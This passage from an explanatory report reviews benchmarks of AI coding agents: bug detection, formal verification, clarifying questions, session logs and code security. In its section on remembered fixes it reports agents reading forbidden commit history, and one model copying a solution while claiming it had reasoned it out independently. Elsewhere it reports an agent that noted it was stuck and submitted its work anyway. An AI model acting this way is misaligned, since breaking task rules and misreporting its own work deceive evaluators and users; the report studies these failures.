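| Average of all twelve | 63.1% | 61.3% | 49.9% |

When the models wrote inputs with knowledge of the bug, 86.4% of the inputs were valid, but many of these didn't trigger it. Skill at writing code also didn't guarantee skill at finding faults, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most puzzles but detected and exposed fewer than half of the bugs.

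A poor test can also make a repair worse. Models told that a program was buggy repaired it 58.6% of the time without any test, but only 51.8% of the time when they first wrote their own test. The rate fell because tests that missed the fault led models to change the wrong thing. Salesforce warns on its *VIBEPASS* page that systems in which one model writes code, another reviews it and a third repairs it depend on this ability.

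Bansal and colleagues made the benchmark hard by keeping only puzzles that at least two of three earlier models had failed to solve. The twelve models also date from early 2026 or before, and AI reviewers improved considerably over the following months.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured that improvement on 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and asked agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its first five comments identified the bug. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs. Claude Opus 5, released five months later, found 71.9% at an average cost of about $3 per review.

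The study also shows how far human and AI blind spots overlap. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and people found the other half only later. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed, so bugs that are hard for people tend to be hard for the agent too. Together they caught 82.1%, compared with the 86% one would expect if their misses were independent. That is much closer to independent than to identical, which is a good argument for using both. (The 50% for people follows from how Yang and colleagues chose the bugs, and bugs that nobody has ever found aren't in the benchmark at all.)

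Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the diff. On another 800 tasks from a large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Agents also sometimes relied on a misleading description of the change, which is another way a reviewer can repeat the author's mistake. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching code, and Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten steps. Agents were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

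Results vary widely between benchmarks. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses 584 defects from another collection of real software issues. The strongest agents found only about a third of them, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. These defects had all got past the original review, as had the harder half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, but that explains only part of the gap between the two benchmarks' results.

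Yang and colleagues counted the known bugs an agent found but not its false alarms, which can be common. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code as failing its requirements. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

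The share of correct changes that the reviewer rejects matters a great deal if it can block a release. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes are faulty and the reviewer catches all 10. If it also rejects 2% of the 90 correct changes, about 2 of its 12 rejections are mistaken. If it rejects 59% of them, about 53 of its 63 rejections are mistaken, and the team will soon stop taking its rejections seriously.

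### Code that comes with a proof

A formal proof can rule out a whole class of faults for every possible input. Proofs used to take so much expert labour that few projects used them, but models are changing that quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "vericoding" for having a model write code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code satisfies it. In September 2025, the models tested succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

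By May 2026, the remaining difficulty seemed to be writing both specifications and proofs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competition problems. From a plain description, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but a correct formal specification for only 57.16%. Given both the specification and the code, it produced a proof for 13.82%. It produced all three from the description alone for 6.76%.

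The difficulty with proofs largely disappeared within months. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems needed for the benchmark's problems, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. Opus 5.5 could revise its proofs and worked in Lean, so the figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's. It also started from existing specifications and code, so the result leaves open the harder question for the clinic, which is whether a model can turn the owner's wishes into the right specification.

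Whole projects are harder than competition problems because the proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write code and prove it correct for 43 projects, each with up to a few hundred specifications. In August 2026, the best agent, which again used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. Newer models would probably complete more.

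A proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the specification is right. Lahiri describes a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Djinnlang's rule that a specification must allow exactly one output would have exposed this flaw, but most verification systems have no such rule. Xie and colleagues also found 60 incomplete specifications in their own benchmark by checking whether each one rejected deliberately wrong answers.

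Verification sometimes shows almost nothing about whether a program does what the user wanted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating verified Python code. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of those came with no statement of what the result should be. The verifier had checked, for instance, that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right. In the researchers' own system, which requires each proof to refer to a written specification, 11% to 15% of verified programs still failed hidden tests.

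A verified program can also be too slow or use too much memory to be useful. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers converted these to Python and ran the ordinary tests, 6 passed, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The specifications didn't include speed or memory, so the proofs didn't cover them.

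### Rebuilding a game and building from a wish

Sometimes a working program already serves as the specification. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*. This used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the work suits agents because they can check the result automatically against the original. For example, an agent can turn its code into a finished program, compare that with the game, and keep trying until the two match. Nobody has to describe what the game should do, because the agent only has to match the original, including its bugs.

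The clinic's owner has no existing app for the agent to match, so the agent could work on the booking app for a week and pass every check it wrote without learning that the clinic has a second doctor.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can use an automatic check to train a model as well as to test it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), rewarding a model when a verifier accepted its work raised its success rate on a set of Dafny programs from 66.1% to 93.5%. No comparable signal exists for whether an app suits a particular clinic. Rapid progress on proofs and game code is therefore weak evidence of equal progress on guessing what an owner wants.

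Many projects fall between the two. If the clinic were replacing an older booking system, an agent could feed last year's bookings into both systems and list every difference. That would reveal the second doctor immediately. The owner would still have to review the differences, because some would be mistakes in the old system that the new one corrected.

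## Do models build what the user meant?

Users can safely leave a requirement unstated if the model guesses it correctly or asks about it. Logs of real sessions show how often users have to correct a coding agent, and experiments with deliberately incomplete requests show whether agents notice what is missing.

### How often users correct coding agents

SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues have kept expanding, is the largest collection of logs. Its September 2026 version covers 589 users and 707 public repositories. By the researchers' 99% measure, 41.1% of sessions were vibe coding. In another 25.0%, agents wrote none of the committed code, and people used them for help such as explanations and debugging. Vibe coding's share of sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

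In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data, users pushed back after 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that the result was broken. In another 4.5% of turns, they interrupted the agent before it had finished. Pushback was about as common in vibe coding sessions, where the agent writes all the code, as in the other sessions.

The 45.7% also counts users who changed their minds, so it isn't an error rate. But few users seem to have changed their overall goal. Baumann and colleagues labelled the user a "mind changer" in only 4.6% of vibe coding sessions, compared with 8.0% of other sessions. They labelled far more users "expert nitpickers", who stick to one goal. So most pushback was probably about details that the agent got wrong or that the user hadn't mentioned, sometimes because the user only thought of them after seeing the result.

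Users pushed back most on work they could see. In a large group of requests about user interfaces, the pushback rate was 74%. This fits the earlier argument that users correct the choices they can see, although interfaces may also be harder to get right. Users also tended to interrupt just before the agent started coding. Finishing a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns but only 0.1% of all actions, so many people evidently read a plan when they get one.

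Language models assigned all these labels, so the figures are rough. The model that labelled pushback agreed with human judges on whether the user was pushing back at all in 79 of 100 messages. For user types, the agreement was 69 out of 100.

A model also rated how successful each session was. The average rating was 73.2 out of 100, and 87.5% of sessions got at least 50. But if a user abandons an agent's work without committing anything, the session may never enter the data. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average would be 58.6.

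Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which is lower than the rate of pushback. Many messages need no clarification, though, such as a request to commit the finished work. The logs can't show how often a question would have prevented a correction.

### What the session logs show about waste, cost and security

Users committed 59.4% of the code that agents wrote. They deleted 29.8% before committing, and agents rewrote most of the rest. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand and found that 92 didn't reappear in any form, so most of the deleted code was discarded. In the April version of the data, the share of agent code that users committed was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the later data also includes many more projects and a larger share of agents other than Claude Code.

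A user keeping the code is only weak evidence that the agent built what they meant. Users also keep code they haven't read, and a draft they throw away may have helped them decide what they wanted.

Vibe coding also cost more for each line that users kept:

| Who wrote the committed code | Median cost per 100 lines | Median time per 100 lines | Security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
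| The user alone | $1.33 | 7.6 minutes | 0.12 |
| The user and the agent | $0.92 | 5.5 minutes | 0.15 |
| The agent (over 99%) | $2.71 | 10.7 minutes | 0.47 |

The difference in cost between vibe coding and shared work remained after Baumann and colleagues adjusted for the kind of request and project. The times leave out any coding the user did before or after the session, which makes the first two rows look better than they should. Cost per line is also a poor measure of value, because an agent that solves a problem in ten lines looks worse than one that takes a hundred. The cost and time figures cover only the 48% of sessions that the researchers could clearly match to commits.

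The security figures come from Semgrep, a static analysis tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns. The researchers ran it before and after each commit and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.8 times as many new warnings per line as human-written ones. A third of all new warnings came from a single rule against GitHub automation files referring to an outside component by a label that can later point to different code. Breaking that rule is a risk, but a much less direct one than a page that shows a patient's records to a stranger, a flaw that a pattern search could easily miss.

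The ratio may also be inflated. The rate across all commits was 0.13 warnings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools every line, vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of the lines, despite accounting for 41% of sessions, so the human-only commits must have been very large. They may have included data or automatically generated files, which would make human-written code look safer per line than it is.

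The comparison can't show that handing the writing to an agent caused the extra cost or warnings, because users were not randomly assigned to a way of working. They may vibe code different tasks from those they code by hand, or take less care when they vibe code. The users also chose to install a logging tool and work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own repository.

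### Whether agents notice what is missing

If researchers remove a known piece of information from a request, they can tell when an agent should have asked for it. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 real issues from open-source projects. OpenAI's GPT-4o shortened each issue and also played the user, answering questions from the full version. Without encouragement, the agents almost never asked anything.

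When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask questions, it failed to ask on 44% of the incomplete issues and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. When it was told that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Other models responded much less sensibly. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly it was encouraged, while Llama 3.1 70B came to ask on nearly every issue, complete or not. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that being able to ask a question and judging when to ask it are separate skills.

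A harder test from April 2026 found the same weakness in stronger models. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, prepared 150 software tasks and 150 database queries, each with three to five obstacles that the agent could overcome only by asking. Some requests lacked a necessary value, some were ambiguous and some contradicted themselves. One query, for example, asked for "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who gave useful answers only to questions about one of the obstacles. The results for the software tasks were:

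| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Obstacles it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

(A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.)

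The drop is so steep because an agent has to overcome every obstacle to solve a task. Suppose a task has four obstacles, and the agent has a 35% chance of asking about each one, independently. Its chance of asking about all four is then 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%. On the database queries, Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2% of the obstacles and solved 39.3% of the tasks.

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking for clarification. Their benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents overlooked missing details. But it exaggerates how often missing details cause failure in ordinary requests, because a model can guess many of those details correctly.

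When the GPT models failed, they mostly didn't detect that anything was missing and went ahead on a wrong assumption. Opus 4.6 more often detected a problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of the reasoning records from one class of its failures, it noted that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Training can improve this. The researchers trained a much smaller model, giving it a reward of 0.3 for each question about an obstacle, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of obstacles it uncovered. The model became better at asking questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about recognising when it lacks information. Newer models may well have improved in the same way.

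### How much the answers improve the result

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest experiment to commissioning a real app. It based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and was told to clarify it before coding. A model that knew all the requirements played the client and answered the agent's questions. The agent then had to build the software without further help, and it succeeded only if the result passed every acceptance test.

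Li and colleagues tested two of the cheaper models with no questions, with questions and with the complete requirements:

| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

By asking questions, each model recovered more than half of the performance it had lost to missing information. But the models stopped asking too early. The nine models in the study had complete information on only about 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they started to build.

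The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks, though it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to help write the tasks and tests. Each task had about five requirements, and the model met 88.5% of them overall. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed only about 54% of the tasks (0.885⁵). Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, as one would expect if some tasks are harder or one misunderstanding affects several requirements.

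Li and colleagues also tested how well each agent had understood the client. After the questions ended, they started a separate run from the same conversation and asked it what the software should do. Software built by GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, failed the tests for about 11% of requirements. The separate run had described two-thirds of those requirements correctly, so most of Astra's failures came from building the software rather than from misunderstanding the client. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the separate run correctly described a third of the failed requirements. In one case, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for badly formed data and return an empty result for valid data with no entries, but the program it wrote treated one kind of badly formed data as valid and empty.

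A real client would be harder to work with. The simulated one had every requirement from the start, and a second copy of the same model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The clinic's owner might not know the answer, or might give a wrong one. In the original Upwork conversations, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, and an agent that had already stopped asking would have missed them.

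### When to ask, and what needless questions cost

Li and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% when it could mix questions with coding, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, much as the exchange rate application in Sarkar and Drosos's study kept reverting to a single date. They tested this only with the two cheaper models, and stronger ones might do better.

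Asking before looking at anything doesn't work well either. On the database queries of Trinh and colleagues, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because their agents could inspect the project's files before asking. The best order may be to look around, then ask, then write the code. This matters most for a new program, because a missing requirement can affect its whole structure, while a missing detail in a small repair usually affects one part (*ICAE-Bench*, 2026).

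Needless questions cost the user time, and an agent could find every gap simply by asking about everything. Researchers therefore measure both *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and *precision*, the share of its questions that are relevant. They often combine the two into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its F1 is about 14.5%.

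Some clarifying questions waste time because the user can't answer them. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared several ways of asking clarifying questions on 250 incomplete software issues, with the same agent always writing the code. The agent solved 22.4% of the issues without any questions and 41.6% when given the full description. When GPT-5 asked the questions, an average of 5.1 per issue, the agent solved 35.6%. When a small model trained to ask useful questions did so, the agent solved 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions per issue, 41% fewer than GPT-5 asked. The difference in success rates is too small to show which model's questions helped more.

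The model was rewarded during training for asking questions that a user could answer and that mattered to the outcome. It asked more often for error messages and other visible signs of a fault. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking no questions. Even with that reward, the full issue contained answers to only about 37% of the model's questions, roughly the same as for GPT-5. A bug report doesn't include everything its writer knows, so a real user could probably have answered more.

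The clinic's owner can likewise say how many doctors work there but not how the database should handle simultaneous requests.

An agent can also avoid some needless questions by checking whether the answer would change the program. The earlier ClarifyGPT, like TiCoder, wrote several candidate programs and looked for differences in their behaviour, but it asked many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that filters the questions further and uses each answer to decide whether to ask another. The paper reports that this method achieved a higher F1 than Claude Code with the same underlying model on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a set of 419 programming puzzles with details deleted. These puzzles are much simpler than an app, though, and each deleted detail has one correct answer.

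### Whole client briefs

The experiments so far judge software by automatic tests, which don't measure whether a client would be happy with it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring this by using human judges. Its 240 freelance projects each include the brief, the files and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

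An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Human judges then decide whether its work fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard, especially in design. Acceptance criteria for an app's look and feel have the same weakness.

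In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, meaning it matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed that model at 41.3%, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. The best rate has roughly doubled between models released within months of each other.

The index's 23 categories of work include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis as well as software, so the rate for programs alone could be much higher or lower than 41.3%. The index leaves out back-end development, which builds the part of an application that stores data and controls access to it, because the judges couldn't easily evaluate that work in a browser.

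The briefs are also unlike the messages that start most vibe coding sessions. They came from the professionals who had done the work. Mazeika and colleagues checked that the briefs contained enough information and excluded projects that required talking to the client. The index therefore measures how well an agent carries out a complete brief, and an agent could score 100% without asking a question. SWE-Clar does test asking questions, but it leaves out design work that is hard to judge objectively. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 67% on one benchmark and 21% on the other are therefore for quite different jobs, and neither benchmark covers a client who needs to see the first version before knowing what to ask for.

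## Is code that passes its tests also secure?

The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end code, such as the part of the clinic's app that decides who may see a booking. Functional tests can miss mistakes in that code. If a test checks only that patients can open their own bookings, an app that shows every booking to everybody will pass. To measure how often agents write insecure code that passes its tests, researchers need features with known attacks.

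### How SusVibes tests for old vulnerabilities

Zhao and colleagues found these features in the history of open-source projects, where developers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. Each task in their benchmark, SusVibes, works like this:

1. The researchers go back to the version just before the fix, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable.
2. One agent deletes the feature's code, and another writes a request for the missing feature that doesn't mention security.
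3. The coding agent they want to evaluate receives the request and the rest of the project, and writes the feature again.
4. The project's functional tests check whether the feature works, and the tests from the fix check whether the vulnerability has come back.

A test like this is unfair if it requires something the request doesn't imply, or if it rejects a safe solution because it differs from the original developers' solution. Another agent therefore checked that the request justified every line of the fixed code. Five software engineers then read the security tests for 200 tasks, rewrote the tests that were too narrow, and kept 186 of the tasks. These cover 79 types of weakness in 100 Python projects.

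The benchmark has two scores. *FuncPass* is the share of tasks whose solution passes the functional tests, and *SecPass* is the share whose solution passes both the functional and the security tests. SecPass requires working code because a feature that does nothing is perfectly safe. The share of working solutions that are insecure is

1 − SecPass / FuncPass

Zhao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and harness. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, had the highest FuncPass when it ran in a harness called SWE-agent. Its solutions worked 57.0% of the time (FuncPass) and were both working and secure 11.8% of the time (SecPass), so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Across all twelve combinations, SecPass ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. Sonnet 4's SecPass fell from 15.4% when the original solution changed one file to 3.0% when it changed more than two.

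Every task in the benchmark is one that human developers once got wrong, so the 79.3% is not an estimate of how much AI-written code is insecure overall. The developers' own first versions would have a SecPass of zero, so the benchmark also can't show that models write less secure code than people do. (In the SWE-chat logs, vibe-coded commits have 3.8 times as many security warnings per line as code written by people, but that ratio has its own problems.) Code that passes a task resists the attacks in its tests but may have other vulnerabilities.

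### A password check that answers too quickly

One task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent has to write the function that compares a password with the hash stored for an account. Hashing is deliberately slow, to make guessing passwords take longer. If a visitor enters a username that doesn't exist, Django computes a hash anyway, so that the refusal takes as long as it would for a real account.

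Some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners sign in through another service. The secure version of the function runs a fake check for these accounts, which takes about as long as a real one. Sonnet 4's version returned "no" immediately. An attacker who tries a list of names and times the refusals can tell that the quick ones are for real accounts. That helps with targeted phishing or trying passwords stolen from other websites.

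Both versions give the same answer to every password, so a functional test that looks only at the answer can't tell them apart. A reviewer might even prefer Sonnet 4's version, because the fake check in the other version looks like wasted work.

Other failures are easier for a layperson to understand. In a library that keeps website visitors logged in, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that stored the time limit for a login but never enforced it. If the clinic's app had this flaw, someone who copied a patient's login cookie from a shared computer could still use it months later, and the owner could test the app every day without noticing the problem.

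### Telling the agent what to avoid

An obvious remedy is to ask for secure code. Zhao and colleagues had in fact already done this in the main experiment. The feature requests didn't mention security, but the agents also received a general reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The researchers then tried two more specific instructions with Sonnet 4:

| Instruction | FuncPass | SecPass | Working solutions that were secure |
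|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| The agent first picks the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| The researchers name the exact type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Telling the agent the exact weakness increased the number of secure solutions by only about six across the 186 tasks. The instructions made the agent more careful, but it also broke some features that had been correct and secure. When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, it chose about seven per task, although most tasks had only one, and it still often missed the right one.

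This experiment used one model that is now old, and a stronger one might make better use of a hint. The hints were also quite abstract, since a category such as "improper access control" doesn't specify which patient may see what. An acceptance criterion, such as returning an error when a patient opens somebody else's booking, is more concrete and gives the agent something to test. The experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

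### Progress from Sonnet 4 to Fable 5.2

Endor Labs, a software security company, tests commercial coding agents on SusVibes tasks and publishes a ranking. Its scores aren't comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues because it uses the earlier set of 200 tasks, minus those with overly strict tests, and has its own rules against cheating. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent at 55.3% FuncPass and 7.8% SecPass in February 2026. In September, the company's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 87.2% FuncPass and 37.4% SecPass for Claude Fable 5.1.

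Those two results come from different harnesses, which can matter a great deal. In *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026), Compagna reported a SecPass of 29% for Fable 5 in Cursor, about ten points more than the same model got in Claude Code. Looking only at Claude Code gives a fairer picture of the trend:

| Model in Claude Code | FuncPass | SecPass | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
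| Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, the agents got much better at writing code that works, but the share of that code that was secure didn't change. In April 2026, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code. The explanation was that developers can easily train a model on whether tests pass or users complain, whereas a vulnerability causes no visible error until somebody exploits it. That explanation may still be right, but the conclusion was out of date by September, when the secure share had tripled.

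OpenAI's models improved too. In Codex, FuncPass rose from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.1% for GPT-6 Astra, and SecPass rose from 20.1% to 34.1%, according to Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, noticed that about 42% of working solutions were secure for both Astra and Fable 5.1, even though different companies trained them. Haynes took this as a sign that the limit comes from the problem rather than from any one model.

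The row for Fable 5.2, which came out two months later, casts some doubt on that. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* describes the model as no more secure than its predecessor, because its SecPass is practically the same. But Endor Labs rejected 63 of the model's solutions for reproducing a published fix from memory and counted them as failures. Of the working solutions that remained, 57% were secure. This figure is also imperfect, since the tasks the model remembered may differ from the rest.

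Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages imply about 179 scored tasks, so a SecPass of 37% has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way. The rise from 6% to 37% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Remembered fixes and scoring errors

The tasks come from public projects, so the correct answers are public too, and some agents looked them up. SWE-agent with Opus 4.6 used the project's commit history in 163 of 200 tasks, although the instructions forbade it. In another case, Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the software it was supposed to repair, copied the solution character for character, and wrote that the copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently".

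*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) attributes 137 of 182 confirmed cases of cheating to the model reproducing the fix from its training data. The evidence includes long comments that match the published fix word for word, and official vulnerability numbers that appear nowhere in the task. Endor Labs also found mistakes in its own scoring, which counted failed tests without checking which ones had failed. For one task in the image library Pillow, the rules allowed three failures, so a solution with two failures counted as secure even though one of them was the security test.

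After Endor Labs corrected for both problems in June 2026, the SecPass of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. Other scores rose, with GPT-5.4 in Codex gaining 4.5 points. Endor Labs didn't rescore the Sonnet 4 rows, so the starting point of the trend is a little uncertain.

The corrected scores are a better guide to how an agent would do on the clinic's app, because nobody has published a fix for it. For somebody repairing Django, a remembered fix is as good as a new one. The correction requires judgement, because all of a model's knowledge of security comes from its training. An AI judge decides which solutions to reject, and 12 of the 17 it rejected for Fable 5.1 started from a remembered fix but implemented it differently. With remembered fixes included, Opus 5 scores 46.4% and Fable 5.1 scores 41.3%, the reverse of their order in the corrected scores.

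Endor Labs also has a commercial interest in low scores. It sells security tools for coding agents and advertises one on the same page as the league table. It has integrated its product with a security programme run by OpenAI, whose models it ranks. However, university researchers designed the tasks and tests. When Endor Labs repeated four of their early experiments, its SecPass figures were within three points of theirs.

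### Veracode's average

Another security company, Veracode, has found much slower progress. It gives models 80 short programming tasks with no security instructions and checks each answer for a known kind of flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average pass rate at 56%, up from 55%. Over the same period, the share of code that was syntactically correct rose to more than 95%, according to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

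The average pass rate then rose to 62%, according to results Veracode (2026) announced in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%, which Veracode called a record, ahead of a previous high of 68%. But Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the best score rose by only one point.

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares the July and October results for each kind of flaw:

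| Flaw | What can go wrong | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | An attacker can break the protection on stored data | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | Text typed into a form runs as a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text from one user runs as a program in another user's browser | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | Text from a user creates false entries in the program's log | 12% | 12.6% |

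Programmers can usually prevent cross-site scripting with a standard safe function, and a model can learn that pattern from examples. But according to Vonk, preventing log injection requires the model to follow user input through the whole program to the log.

Vonk couldn't reconcile these figures with the headline because none of the four rates rose by more than about three points, so no fixed weighting of them can produce a rise of six points. Veracode must have calculated the two sets of figures differently or changed the weights. It also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the averages describe two different groups. Six of the 11 models in July scored between 50% and 53%, which shows how far an average of the whole market can lag behind the agent someone uses.

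### What agents choose when nobody mentions security

In April 2026, Ong and Vikati (2026) of the research group Amplifying tested a situation closer to the clinic's. They asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 to build the same web application, with logins, file uploads, search and administrator controls. The requests described the features but left the security choices open. The researchers then ran 33 automated attacks and similar checks against the finished code.

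The two agents did about equally well, but their scores depended heavily on the framework they used. They scored between 92% and 96% with FastAPI, a Python framework, and between 73% and 75% with Next.js, a JavaScript one. About half the gap came from protections FastAPI supplies automatically. The rest came from weaker code the agents wrote when the framework didn't provide those protections.

Amplifying describes these decisions as mundane, such as whether the login page slows down after repeated wrong passwords. The clinic's owner would never think to mention that, and would probably also let the agent choose the framework, without realizing that this choice settles much of the app's security. The study covered only twelve sessions and two frameworks, though, and stronger models have since replaced both of the models it tested.

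### Why the scores are so far apart

The best results in these tests are roughly 37%, 73% and 96%. They are compatible because the tests measure different things:

| | Endor Labs (SusVibes tasks) | Veracode | Amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write one feature in a large existing project | Write a short piece of code | Build a new web application |
| Source of difficulty | Human developers once got the feature wrong | The task invites one of four known flaws | Nobody mentions ordinary security choices |
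| Score | Share of tasks with code that works and passes the security tests | Share of tasks without the flaw | Share of security checks passed |

Amplifying reports the highest figures partly because it counts individual checks. An application that passes 96% of them still fails at least one, which may be all an attacker needs. Endor Labs reports the lowest figures partly because the tasks are hard and a solution has to both work and be secure.

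The differences in the trend are harder to explain, but one likely reason is that coding agents can investigate a project before writing code, whereas Veracode judges a model's answer to a short request. For example, one of Endor Labs' tasks involved the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original code let anyone on the network read the log. Fable 5.1 read the project's files for 38 turns, found that the obvious way of serving the log would bypass the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. As agents get better at investigating projects, their scores on large projects can rise even if the model's first answer to a small task hardly changes.

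### Whether better models will solve the problem

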